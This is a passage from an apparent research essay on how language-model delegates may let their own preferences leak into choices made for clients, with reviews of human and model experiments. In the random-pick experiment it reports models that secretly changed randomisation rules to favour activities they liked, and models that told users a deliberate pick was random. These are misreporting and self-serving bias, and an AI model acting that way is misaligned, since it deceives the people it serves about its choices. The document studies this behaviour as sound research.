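West and Kenny (2011), in *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment*, offer a general way to separate accuracy from projection. They treat a judgment as something that two forces pull on at once, one from the truth and one from a source of bias. In a simple version, J is the judgment, T is the truth, B is the judge's own position, and bars mark averages:

J − T̄ = m + a(T − T̄) + b(B − B̄) + error

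The coefficient a is the truth force and b is the bias force. The constant m is the directional bias, or how far judgments are too high or too low on average. A surrogate might track her mother's wishes closely from one illness to the next but always overestimate how much treatment her mother wants. Her a would be high and her m would be positive.

Estimating the two forces together matters because surrogates and patients often want the same things. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.5, and the two people's wishes have the same spread and correlate at 0.4. A regression of the predictions on the patients' wishes alone would give a slope of 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.4, or 0.5. Two-fifths of the surrogates' apparent accuracy would then come from projecting their own wishes onto patients who happen to share them. A regression on the surrogates' wishes alone would give a slope of 0.62, which overstates the projection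 because b is only 0.5.

West and Kenny's model resembles the weighted-average form of the delegation equation. If J is the delegated choice, T the client's best choice and B the language model's unprompted choice, then b is the leak coefficient, as long as the regression also includes the typical-user prior. But West and Kenny's equation doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, so it can also describe a delegate that responds too strongly to the client's goals.

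A bias force above zero can be appropriate. For the surrogate who knows nothing about the patient, and whose own wishes correlate with the patient's at 0.4, the best values are a = 0 and b = 0.4. A delegate with a complete formula for the client's satisfaction should have a = 1 and b = 0, so b = 0.4 would be a serious failure. The regression can measure the bias force in both cases, but judging whether it is a fault requires knowing what information the delegate had.

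### Imposing one's own ideals

Surrogates try to predict what another person wants. People also choose what they think is good for another person, whatever that person wants. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels studied this in *What Motivates Paternalism* (2021) with 303 people in Cologne, whom they called Choice Architects. Each decided which of three payments would be available to a later participant, the Chooser. In one set, the payments were €15 in six months; €2 today plus €9 in six months; and €4 today plus €2 in six months. A Choice Architect could leave all three available, remove one or two, or advise against any of them, and none of this affected her own pay.

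The Choice Architects removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. When they removed an option, they usually said the smaller set was better for the Chooser.

Ambuehl and colleagues then compared these restrictions with the Choice Architects' own choices and found that the most patient people were the strictest. They distinguish two ways in which people might reason from themselves to others. People might hold others to their own ideals, which would produce this pattern. Or they might regret their own impatience and try to protect others from the same mistake, in which case the people who chose impatiently for themselves would be the strictest.

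The researchers tried to avoid creating this link through their own design. The Choice Architects had made their own choices online three to six days earlier, mixed in with questions about risk. Those choices varied the delay and kept the amounts fixed, while the Choosers' options varied the amounts and kept the delay fixed. Two earlier studies of paternalism had presented nearly identical decisions for oneself and for others side by side, and Ambuehl and colleagues warn that anchoring or a wish to seem consistent could make such decisions agree.

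Patient people may have imposed patience because they believed that Choosers shared their values, or because they thought their own values were right whatever the Choosers wanted. Ambuehl and colleagues count both as holding others to one's ideals, so the correlation alone can't distinguish a mistaken belief about Choosers from a motive to override their wishes.

The Choice Architects' beliefs clearly played some part. They guessed what unrestricted Choosers would pick, and their guesses leaned toward their own choices. As a result, patient and impatient Choice Architects expected their restrictions to change the outcome about equally often, even though the patient ones imposed stricter limits. A patient person who thinks most people would wait for the €15 anyway doesn't realize how many people she is overruling. The researchers conclude that the restrictions were misguided even when judged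 by the Choice Architects' own aims.

But the Choice Architects seem to have acted on a view of what would make each Chooser better off, not simply on what he would have picked. In some rounds, they learned how the Chooser had described himself. They expected a patient person who often regretted his decisions to take about €0.83 less today than an impatient person with regrets, yet they let the patient one take about €0.26 more.

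Another condition used induced preferences. Both payments arrived on the same day, one in euros and the other in an experimental currency, and only the Chooser knew the exchange rate. The Choice Architect therefore had no impatience to disapprove of. Restrictions that the Choice Architect described as helpful fell from 26.0% of rounds to 11.7%, so disapproval of impatience probably accounts for more than half of the original 26.0%. The rest could reflect a wish to prevent slips or to be in control, or a misunderstanding of the task. The Choice Architects couldn't have worked out the best option, because they didn't know the exchange rate.

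One might try to separate a language model's beliefs from its motives by telling it what users actually want. If it then stops favoring its own choice, a mistaken belief was probably responsible. If it still favors its own choice, it is not necessarily imposing its preferences. The students who estimated what percentage of people had worn the sandwich board had no preference to impose, yet their own choice still influenced their estimates after they had heard about 20 other people.

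### When a model should rely on what users usually want

A delegate with incomplete instructions has to fill the gaps, and can sensibly start from what most people want. Suppose a client asks a model to spend "about 80 dollars" on the first good. Clients' true wishes average 60 dollars with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in the rough figures they give have a standard deviation of 5. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of 15²/(15² + 5²), or 0.9, on the client's figure and 0.1 on the average wish, so the model should spend 78 dollars.

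The same answer counted as a two-dollar error for the client with the formula x^0.8 · y^0.2, because that formula makes 80 the best choice whatever other clients want. A typical-user prior is therefore legitimate for the first client but a mistake for the client with the formula, even if the model does the same thing for both.

An experimenter can use this difference by varying how much the instructions leave open. If the gap between clients' figures and their true wishes had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 5, the right answer would be 70. A model that used the prior correctly would give 70 for the unreliable figure, 78 for the fairly reliable one and 80 for the formula.

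The answers to the vague requests are poor evidence of leakage, because a model's own preferences may also have more influence when there is more to interpret, as happens with people. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports a larger false consensus effect when people answered a general version of a question than a specific one. People who made different choices also tended to interpret the options differently, in ways that reflected their choices. When the researchers led people to interpret the options in the same way, those people tended to make the same choice.

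If the model still falls short of 80 with the formula, it could be treating the formula as approximate. Users often describe what they want incompletely or loosely, and a model trained to allow for this may do so even when it shouldn't. To test for this, researchers can state in the prompt that the formula is exact and covers everything the client cares about. If the answer then rises from 78 to 80, the model was treating the client's description as inexact. A model that is unsure of its arithmetic might also have good reason to hedge toward the answer for a typical client, but that hedging should disappear when the problem is trivial.

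According to *Support Models of Social Projection* (2016), people overestimate the popularity of their favorite option partly because they give too little weight to the alternatives when a question lumps them together. Listing the less-liked alternatives separately substantially reduced this overestimate. If models behave similarly, asking how many users would choose milk "rather than something else" would mix more of the model's own preference into its estimate of what users want than asking about milk, juice, tea and water one by one.

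Dawes's argument also applies differently to language models. A person's choice is one observation, which she can add to what she knows about other people. A model learned to choose by training on text from a great many people, and then through further training, often on people's judgments of its answers. Its unprompted choice may therefore be closer to an average over many people than to one person's choice. If so, it could be an excellent guide to what an unknown client wants. But it would add little to what the model already expects users to want, since both would come from much the same evidence. Adjusting that expectation toward the model's own choice would count the evidence twice.

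The direction of influence may also be different in a model. Krueger and Clement could reasonably assume that students had their own tastes and used them to guess what other people liked. A model may have no taste for milk apart from what it learned about how people feel about milk. In that case, its unprompted choice is only an estimate of what the typical user likes, and calling it the model's own preference would be misleading.

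The experimenter can survey real users to check whether the model overestimates how many of them share its choices, as Krueger and Clement did with people and the personality statements. If it does, its stated expectations contain some projection, which makes them a poor control. The most useful goods to test are probably those where later training has moved the model's choices away from the choices of the people whose text it learned from.

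## Measuring what a model chooses when no goal is assigned

The leak coefficient is a share of the distance to the model's own choice, so the experimenter has to know that choice. The running example assumed that a model with no client would split 100 dollars 60/40. A real model might answer 60/40 to one wording and 50/50 to another, or favor whichever good comes first. Noise in this measurement makes a real leak look smaller, and researchers disagree about how much stable preference models have.

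### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can name a favorite task without having to do it, so Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. Each model wrote A or B on the first line of its reply and started the task below.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Some jobs were dull, like this one, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues. Among jobs that needed equally long answers, models usually chose the shorter version more often for dull work than for creative work. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models.

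In another experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. To create them, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a model invent questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by questions that called for explaining concepts or troubleshooting. All the models tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

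The last experiment used tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of real work from 44 occupations. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

These prompts still asked which option the model would prefer, so some choices may reflect what models have learned to say about themselves. Wang and colleagues also gave each model free time, with no options to choose from. A labeling model classed 336 of the models' 400 essays as "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common topics. The models differed more when they had a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and other mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

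To turn the forced choices into scores, Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a score b_i. When i comes first and j second,

log(odds of choosing i) = b_i − b_j + a

where a is the advantage of coming first. They converted the results to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The best-liked and least-liked kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the former about 97% of the time if order had no effect.

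The order in which tasks were presented had a large effect on some models. For Llama 3.3 70B, coming first was equivalent to 964 extra rating points on the professional tasks, or odds of 257 to 1 between equally rated tasks. The model would choose a task rated 600 points below the alternative 89% of the time if that task came first. The average size of the effect on the professional tasks, whether it favored the first or second task, was 417 points for models that answered without reasoning first and 101 points for the rest.

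The term a removes this bias from the scores only if the bias is the same for every pair. The scores for single questions have another weakness. The researchers compared each question with only nine others, one from each of the other categories, and the scores of two questions can't be compared unless a chain of comparisons links them. An experimenter who needs the model's own choice for each item should therefore trust the category scores more than the scores for single questions.

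### What agreement between models implies

Models had fairly similar preferences. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for categories of question, 0.63 for single questions, 0.53 for sectors of the economy, and 0.46 for single professional tasks. This agreement suggests that the rankings are reliable, because two models with unrelated errors would be unlikely to agree this much by chance across hundreds of choices.

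But the agreement between models makes the typical-user prior harder to rule out. Suppose each model's score for an item is the sum of a part all models share and a private part unrelated between models. The correlation between two models is then the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part, which would be about four-fifths for the categories. Companies train their models on much of the same text and on similar feedback, so the models probably have similar expectations of what users want. The shared part would include those expectations and any real preferences that training gives to every model, so the correlation can't separate the two.

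Agreement between models also weakens the check that uses another model's choices. If the experimenter puts the delegate's own choices and another model's choices into the same regression, and the two correlate at 0.79, the variance of the estimated leak is about 2.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.46, it is only about 1.3 times. Specific tasks, where models agree less, are therefore better than broad categories for identifying whose preference is leaking, if the experimenter can measure them reliably.

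Some of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found are hard to explain as guesses about users. Models preferred answering invented questions that resembled their own idle writing to answering Quora questions, which real people had asked. People who bring dull work to a model presumably want all of it done. A client who earns a fixed sum for every temperature converted, for example, would want the longer list. A delegate that chose the shorter one would be making an error that matches its own aversion to tedium and probably goes against what a typical user wants. However, as Wang and colleagues point out, a preference for "leisure" could really be a preference for some other feature that those questions share.

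### Trade-offs against a stated goal

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which predates the study of gambles for tokens, found much less order in models' choices. Eight models played a game in which picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Picking 3 also brought something that might be bad for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. One version replaced this penalty with free time for picking 2. A model that had preferences about these outcomes should give up the third point once the stakes were high enough.

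Only five of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4%) showed a coherent trade-off, either gradual or with a clear threshold. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, which counts just the four threshold cases.) The researchers detected no trade-off in 26 combinations (54.2%).

These figures probably understate how orderly the choices were. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in one direction across all eleven levels of severity, with 50 answers at each level, so a little sampling noise could make a model fail the test. When the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities, how often GPT-4o gave its main choice varied by 90 percentage points across the levels. The researchers still classed this trade-off as weak because the changes did not all go in one direction.

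The prompt also told the model that its goal was to maximize points, so a model that ignored a threat to its computing power may have been indifferent to the threat or may have been following instructions. Claude 4.1 Opus didn't respond to severity in five of the six versions, but it gave up the third point as soon as the severity of deletion rose above zero. It seems more likely that the model set most of its preferences aside to pursue the assigned goal than that it had none. The game is therefore closer to a delegated task than to an unprompted choice, and it can't show how coherent a model's preferences would be without an assigned goal.

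### Preferences that move with the presentation

Buchanan and Foster gave their models no goal beyond choosing the investment they preferred. Each option had an average return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the model replied with a single letter. For seven models with open internals, the researchers read the scores behind the two letters, and for the other five they sampled repeated answers. They then fitted the utility function

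V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Consider a safer investment that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and a riskier one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 25. The quantity in brackets is 136 for the first and 725 for the second, so a chooser takes the riskier one if β is below 4/589, or about 0.0068. Models at the two ends of the range would choose differently.

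The same model can also choose differently when the wording changes. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 when full sentences described the investments and 0.00015 when a compact table did. Given the same numbers, it would choose the safer investment in one case and the riskier one in the other. Gemma 4 31B was much steadier, with estimates between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. An experimenter can't assume that one model's choices are stable because another's are.

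Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders, which cancels any bonus for the option labeled A, even if the bonus differs from pair to pair. They found that it did differ, which a single position term for the whole experiment would not allow for.

When shown the same two investments in both orders, the open models sometimes picked the same position both times, whichever investment was there. This never happened when one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and in 42% when the two investments had equal estimated utility. Averaging over the two orders makes a model that does this look indifferent. That is accurate about the investments, but the experimenter should still report how often position decided the choice.

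Telling a model to reason before choosing may not reduce the position effect. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, and the effect grew in all of them. This seems to conflict with the smaller biases that Wang and colleagues found in reasoning models. One possible explanation is that developers had trained most of those models to reason at length, while the small models were only following an instruction.

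### Dividing money with another player

The published measurements closest to the 60/40 split come from the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a pot of money with another. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran the game on ten open models. If the second player rejected the offer, the first kept everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing.

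Cook and colleagues explained the offers with a standard theory of inequality aversion. If the first player offers a share p of the pot, the value of the outcome to that player is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the player keeps. The weight α penalizes keeping more than half, and β (unrelated to the risk parameter above) penalizes keeping less. Below an even split, raising the offer by one cent costs the player a cent and reduces the inequality by two cents, so it is worthwhile if α is above 0.5. Above an even split, raising the offer is never worthwhile. Without noise, the player should therefore offer half if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

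Except for Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17, the estimates of α ranged from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2. These figures are converted from the logarithms that Cook and colleagues report. Gemma 3's offers never varied, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate its weights. They cite typical weights of 0.42 and 0.49 for people, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

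It is uncertain how much more, because different weights in their formula can produce the same offers. They assume an offer's probability is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where λ measures noise. A player with α = 1.5, β = 1.5 and λ = 0.4 would make every offer with the same probability as one with α = 1, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, because halving the noise makes up for the weaker aversion. The offers do show whether α is above 0.5, and for most of these models it is.

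The role the prompt gave the model could matter more than the money. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% of the pot when it was advising the first player and about 45% when it was playing. Advising resembles delegation, although nobody had told the model what the player wanted. A model that favors fairness in its own choices may therefore not do so when it works for someone else.

Disguising the game as a currency trade also moved offers toward zero. The disguise changes the situation as well as the wording, since a trader has less reason than a player to be fair to the other side. It may also have kept the models from recalling research on the game. When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4 to justify an offer of 40%, it cited game theory and the offers that people commonly accept. If the models were drawing on that research, their apparent preference was partly a report of what people do, which is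 another form of the typical-user prior.

### Consistent choices can serve the wrong person

Economists can test whether a series of purchases could come from one stable set of preferences. They link a shopper's revealed preferences into chains and check her purchases against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. The axiom requires that if a chain ranks bundle X at least as high as bundle Y, the shopper never buys Y when X would have cost her strictly less. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains that the axiom is useful because of a theorem by Sydney Afriat, which shows that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them all.

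Suppose a shopper has $100. When the first good costs $1 and the second $2, she buys 20 units of the first and 40 of the second. When the prices are reversed, she buys 40 of the first and 20 of the second. Each time, she could have bought the other bundle for $80, so each purchase implies that she prefers the bundle she chose. These preferences contradict each other, so no single utility function can explain both purchases. A common measure of such inconsistency, the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest fraction by which one can multiply the budgets in these comparisons to remove the contradictions. It is 0.8 here and 1 for consistent choices.

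In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues applied the test to GPT-3.5, now an old model, with budgets that involved risk, time, other people and food. GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's. In the risk version, the chooser divides 100 points between two accounts, one of which is chosen at random to pay out. The exchange rates between points and money change over 25 rounds. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) later ran this version on four models.

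The budgets varied enough for the test to catch random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed it. Chen and colleagues also built artificial choosers by drawing 25 decisions at random from those GPT had made. Only 8% to 26% of these failed, compared with at least 95% of those built from people's decisions. GPT seems to have followed much the same rule on every run. A model could follow such a rule without weighing the options, because one that ignored the exchange rates and always divided its points 50/50 would get a perfect score.

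Passing the test also doesn't show whose utility the choices serve, because the test can detect erratic choices but not a consistent bias. The client with the utility x^0.8 · y^0.2 wants 80% of her budget spent on the first good at any prices. A delegate that always spends 60/40 behaves exactly as if it were maximizing x^0.6 · y^0.4, so it satisfies the axiom. Yet its client is no better off than if she had lost almost $9 of her $100 and the delegate had spent the rest correctly. A delegate that leaks a tenth of the way toward 60/40 and always spends 78/22 also passes, as does one that drifts toward an even split and always spends 77/23.

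A consistency test can even fail a good delegate. The inconsistent shopper above spends 80% of her money on the second good and then 80% on the first, which is what a faithful delegate would do at those prices for two clients with mirror-image preferences. If the experimenter pools the purchases made for both clients, the faithful delegate fails the test, while a delegate that ignores both clients and always spends 60/40 passes. Andrews recommends testing consistency within a single role for a related reason, and warns that consistent choices can serve a terrible objective.

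The test is more useful when the model has no client to serve and the experimenter only wants to know whether it has a stable preference. Even then, a single pass is limited evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of decision.

### What a usable measure needs

The model should give much the same answer when asked again. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tastes in film, set its consistency standards before the analysis. Each model had to answer the same comparison consistently at least 95% of the time over ten repetitions, and its rankings from five separate runs had to correlate above 0.80 on average. Repetition alone is a weak test, since a model that always picks the first option passes it.

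The experimenter therefore needs to present every item in both orders and check that the model's strongest leanings are on the same items in each. Varying the wording is no substitute, because different wordings can share the same bias. They did when *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how a user's opinion shifted OLMo-3 7B's answers to different questions. The results from two wordings agreed at 0.92, but their reliability across answer orders was −0.01. That study compared models only if their median reliability across orders was at least 0.5, which seems a sensible minimum here too.

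The experimenter still needs to try several wordings and settings. In an experiment on how models compare countries, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rewording the question produced a significant shift in 10% of its comparisons, while changing the deployment context did so in 37%. If the delegate will work as a shopping assistant, the experimenter should measure its unprompted choices with the same system prompt and tools, removing only the client and the goal. One of the wordings in the film study asked what would suit an audience, and the researchers expected it to give a different ranking. Answers to such a question belong with the typical-user prior, not in the average for the model's own choice.

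Averaging over wordings can mislead if a model has more than one set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single ranking is often not the best description of a model's preferences. A model that chooses an 80/20 split for half the wordings and 40/60 for the rest averages 60/40, which it never chose. The experimenter should look at the individual answers before treating their average as the model's own choice.

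Finally, the options have to match those in the delegated task. A lead of 600 Elo points means a model would nearly always choose one task over another, but it doesn't show how the model would divide 100 dollars between them. To estimate a leak in dollars, the experimenter needs to know how the model splits the same budget between the same goods at the same prices when no goal is assigned. If the delegated task is to pick from menus, the experimenter needs the model's choice probabilities on those menus, again with no goal assigned.

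## Delegated tasks with a known right answer

Knowing what a model chooses for itself is useful only alongside a task in which it chooses for someone else and the experimenter knows the right answer. The Choosing Activities experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closest to combining the two. In it, the model breaks a tie between two activities for a client who wants a random pick. The right answer is therefore a 50% chance of each, and any departure from 50% favors one of them.

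### A choice that should be random

The list had 100 activities that a group of friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from mundane ones like hiking in a state park to controversial ones like hunting or a political rally. Each model first rated how much it liked each activity, from 0 to 100. The researchers asked in five wordings, four times each, and averaged the 20 scores. Activities that were polarizing, risky or expensive tended to score low. In a new conversation, friends who couldn't agree asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. The researchers drew 10,000 pairs from the list, calculated how often the model picked each activity, and correlated these rates with the ratings.

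Because the right answer is set at 50%, shrinkage to the centre cannot be mistaken for a preference, though it could mask one by pulling answers toward 50%. A habit of picking the first option has little effect on the results, because random pairing puts each activity first about half the time. The experiment therefore needs no mirror-image clients.

The models had three versions of the task. In one they had no tools, in another they could read a clock that gave the time to six decimal places of a second, and in the third they could flip a fair coin. These are the correlations between ratings and picks:

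| Model and reasoning setting | No tools | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

With 100 activities, a correlation within about 0.2 of zero is compatible with no bias, so none of the coin-flip results shows bias. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also showed no bias at maximum reasoning effort. The correlation of −0.24 for Opus 4.8 would mean it leaned slightly away from activities it liked, but with so many comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

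A correlation measures how closely the picks follow the ratings, not how many picks the ratings changed. If the selection rates ran only from 49% to 51% but in perfect order of preference, the correlation could still be close to 1 with enough data. Here each activity appeared in about 200 pairings, so chance alone would give the rates a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. For GPT-5.5's correlation to reach 0.82 despite that noise, the part of its selection rates that follows the ratings must have a standard deviation of at least about 5 points, so its bias was more than slight.

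Betley and colleagues measure the size of the effect as 2(p − 0.5), where p is how often the model picks the activity it rates higher. A model that does this 70% of the time scores 0.4, as if it took its favorite in four cases out of ten and chose at random in the other six. This score equals the leak coefficient if the model would always take its favorite when choosing for itself. If it would do so only 90% of the time, the leak coefficient is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 0.5. We can't tell from the experiment which figure is right, because it collected the model's ratings and not its free choices.

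### What the clock and the coin say about competence

Choosing at random is hard for a model with no tools, because it has to give both activities the same probability, and any inclination toward one will tilt the answer. So the bias in the first column could come from incompetence, where the model tries to be random, fails, and picks the activity it likes. A model that can't interpret a client's formula and falls back on its own split would be making a similar mistake.

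A clock lets the model make a random choice, which it can't do on its own. Checking whether the last digit of the time is even or odd is about as good as a coin toss, provided the model decides beforehand which activity "even" stands for. GPT-5.5 read the clock in every response, yet its correlation fell only to 0.53, and Gemini's hardly changed.

Models often went wrong by reading the clock first and choosing the rule afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run it read the time and then declared that an even number meant option 1, which was Mount Baldy. In another run the same rule would have picked the nightclub, so it used a different rule that picked Mount Baldy again. Occasionally a model set its rule in advance, then changed it without saying so when the result went against its favorite.

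A careless model might also choose its rule late, but carelessness alone would favor each activity about equally often. Changing the rule only after an unwelcome result is even harder to explain as carelessness. An inability to randomize therefore does not explain the bias that remained when the model had the clock.

It is less clear whether choosing the rule late was itself a mistake. An experimenter could check by comparing pairs of activities that the model rates equally with pairs that it rates far apart. If the model chooses its rule late equally often for both, the lateness is a slip in procedure that happens to let its preferences influence the choice. If it does so more often when the ratings are far apart, the preference is probably affecting the procedure too.

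The coin leaves less room for this, because heads conventionally means the first option. A model could still ignore the coin or misreport it, but the correlations near zero suggest that these models seldom did. A client's exact formula is more like the coin than the clock, because there is only one obvious way to apply it. That is some reason to expect a small leak in the budget example, at least from a model that can do the arithmetic. The friends also had little to lose from a biased pick. A model might let its own taste break a tie but still put the client first when a wrong choice would harm her.

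GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both generally less biased when they reasoned more. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may intend to be fair but need enough reasoning to correct an implicit bias. Writing out some reasoning didn't seem to help, since Opus 4.8's bias without tools was about the same whether or not its answers included reasoning. An intention to be fair also can't explain every case, because the researchers describe many in which a model decided in its reasoning to pick a particular activity, then told the friends that the pick was random.

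### Taste or concern for the user

A model might steer the friends away from a nightclub to protect their money and health. Betley and colleagues checked for this with their ratings of user welfare, which were also averages of 20 answers per activity.

Both sets of ratings predicted the picks. For GPT-5.5 without tools, the correlation was 0.82 with the preference ratings and 0.80 with the welfare ratings. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove from the picks and from one set of ratings whatever the other set can predict, and then correlate what is left:

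| Model and setting | Preference, controlling for welfare | Welfare, controlling for preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5, clock | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no tools | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 0.14 | 0.35 |

In most rows, the model's own preferences explain its picks better than concern for the user does. Opus 4.8 is the exception, since concern for the user explains its picks better. GPT-5.5 without tools seems to have acted on both.

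The two sets of ratings still overlap too much for a firm conclusion. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 for GPT-5.5. One of the five preference wordings may have added to the overlap, because it asked how much the model would like *the user* to do the activity. Measurement error in the welfare ratings would also make the model's taste look more important than it is.

The welfare ratings also don't measure the typical-user prior. Bottle service, for example, may be both bad for people and popular. If a model picks what it expects most groups of friends to enjoy, neither set of ratings measures that expectation, though both would probably correlate with it. The experiment would also need the models' guesses about what a typical group would choose.

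The model's own choice is harder to obtain here because a language model can't go hiking. Even with no friends in the story, it would be choosing between imaginary outings. Tasks that the model can carry out would be better. A user could ask the model to pick one of two questions at random and answer it, and the experimenter could offer the model the same two questions without telling it to choose randomly. Betley and colleagues' clock and coin would work just as well in that experiment, and it would supply both the right answer and a real unprompted choice.

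### Clients with numerical goals

Most clients want the best option by some standard rather than a random pick. Gupta (2026) gave models such clients in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, which examines what a company can learn about its customers when AI agents do their buying. If one guest values quiet and another values being near a meeting, their agents may book the same hotel, and its managers won't know whether to invest in soundproofing or transport.

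To study this, Gupta invented four types of client, each with explicit numerical weights on a product's attributes and a penalty that depends on an option's weakest attribute. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, each completed 1,440 tasks, choosing among four options in random order. The products were travel, cloud computing plans or workflow software, but the same mathematics generated all three. Mini chose the best option 73.19% of the time and Nano 55.69%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

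This is a true induced utility, and it produced plenty of errors to study. The errors seem to arise when a model has to combine the weights, the attributes and the penalty. That difficulty is unsurprising, since neither model reasoned before answering. Misreading the client's main priority probably didn't cause the errors, because in a follow-up both models named the largest weight correctly in all 1,200 requests, though these repeated only 12 different prompts.

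Mini's errors were also smaller than Nano's. Mini lost an average of 0.0186 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Nano lost 0.0573. Averaged over only the wrong choices and a handful of failed requests, the losses were about 0.07 for Mini and 0.13 for Nano. Mini's errors were closer to near misses, where a weak preference or an option's position could most easily determine the choice.

The experiment doesn't record what the models would choose without a client. The experimenter could find out by showing them the same menus with the weights removed. But counting the wrong answers that match a model's own favorite wouldn't be enough to show that its preferences caused them. An option that is good on most attributes will often be both the client's second-best option and the model's favorite, so a model that narrowly missed the client's best option would often pick its own favorite by accident.

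Showing each menu to all four types of client would help distinguish preferences from mistakes. A model that ignores the penalty will choose options lopsided toward whatever each client weights most, so its wrong answers will change with the client. A model following its own preferences would instead keep choosing the same option for clients who want different things. Gupta gave both models identical tasks, so each could serve as a comparison for the other. If Mini's errors match Nano's unprompted choices as well as they match Mini's own, they are weak evidence of Mini's preferences. Gupta has published the records and estimates that his main run of 4,800 requests cost $1.11. An unprompted arm on the same menus should cost little more than that.

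### Where the product sits on the page

Gupta shuffled the options but did not report how much their order mattered. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on that in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online store that shows eight products in two rows of four, and generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomized the products' positions and labels such as "Sponsored", and randomly altered prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because the positions were random, any systematic advantage of a position is caused by the position itself.

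The three models studied in detail all favored the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. For GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom right to the top left multiplied its odds of selection, relative to the other products, by almost nine. For Sonnet 4, being in the top row helped a product about as much as adding a quarter of a star to its average rating or halving its price.

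Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect, so an instruction can't replace shuffling the products. The effect also persisted when the models received the products as a plain text list, which means web page layout isn't the only cause.

These purchases had no right answer. The default prompt described a customer with no particular requirements and requested something that would suit "a typical person", so the task called for relying on a typical-user prior. The results are therefore useful as measurements of that prior. Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. The models evidently differ either in their assumptions about what a typical person should buy or in their own preferences, which they attribute to that person.

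Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a right answer. In some, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. When one product cost 1% less, GPT-4o failed to choose it 25.8% of the time, GPT-4.1 9.3% and Sonnet 4 0.5%. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, the failure rates were 71.7%, 15.1% and 28.7% respectively. Larger differences generally led to fewer errors. Newer models generally did better, and all of these models are now old.

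A preference for a brand or style can't cause a wrong choice between identical products, so these tests would make good calibration tasks. If salience causes the errors, most of the wrong choices should be in the positions each model favors, which a reanalysis could check.

The next step would be to replace the identical products with different ones and give the model a client who cares only about price. Suppose a model misses the cheapest of eight identical mousepads 1% of the time, but misses the cheapest of eight different ones 6% of the time. The extra errors could come from a preference, or the added detail on the page could make prices harder to compare. If the wrong picks tend to be mousepads the model chooses when it has no goal, and less often ones it would choose for a typical person, a preference is the more likely cause.

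### Clients who describe themselves

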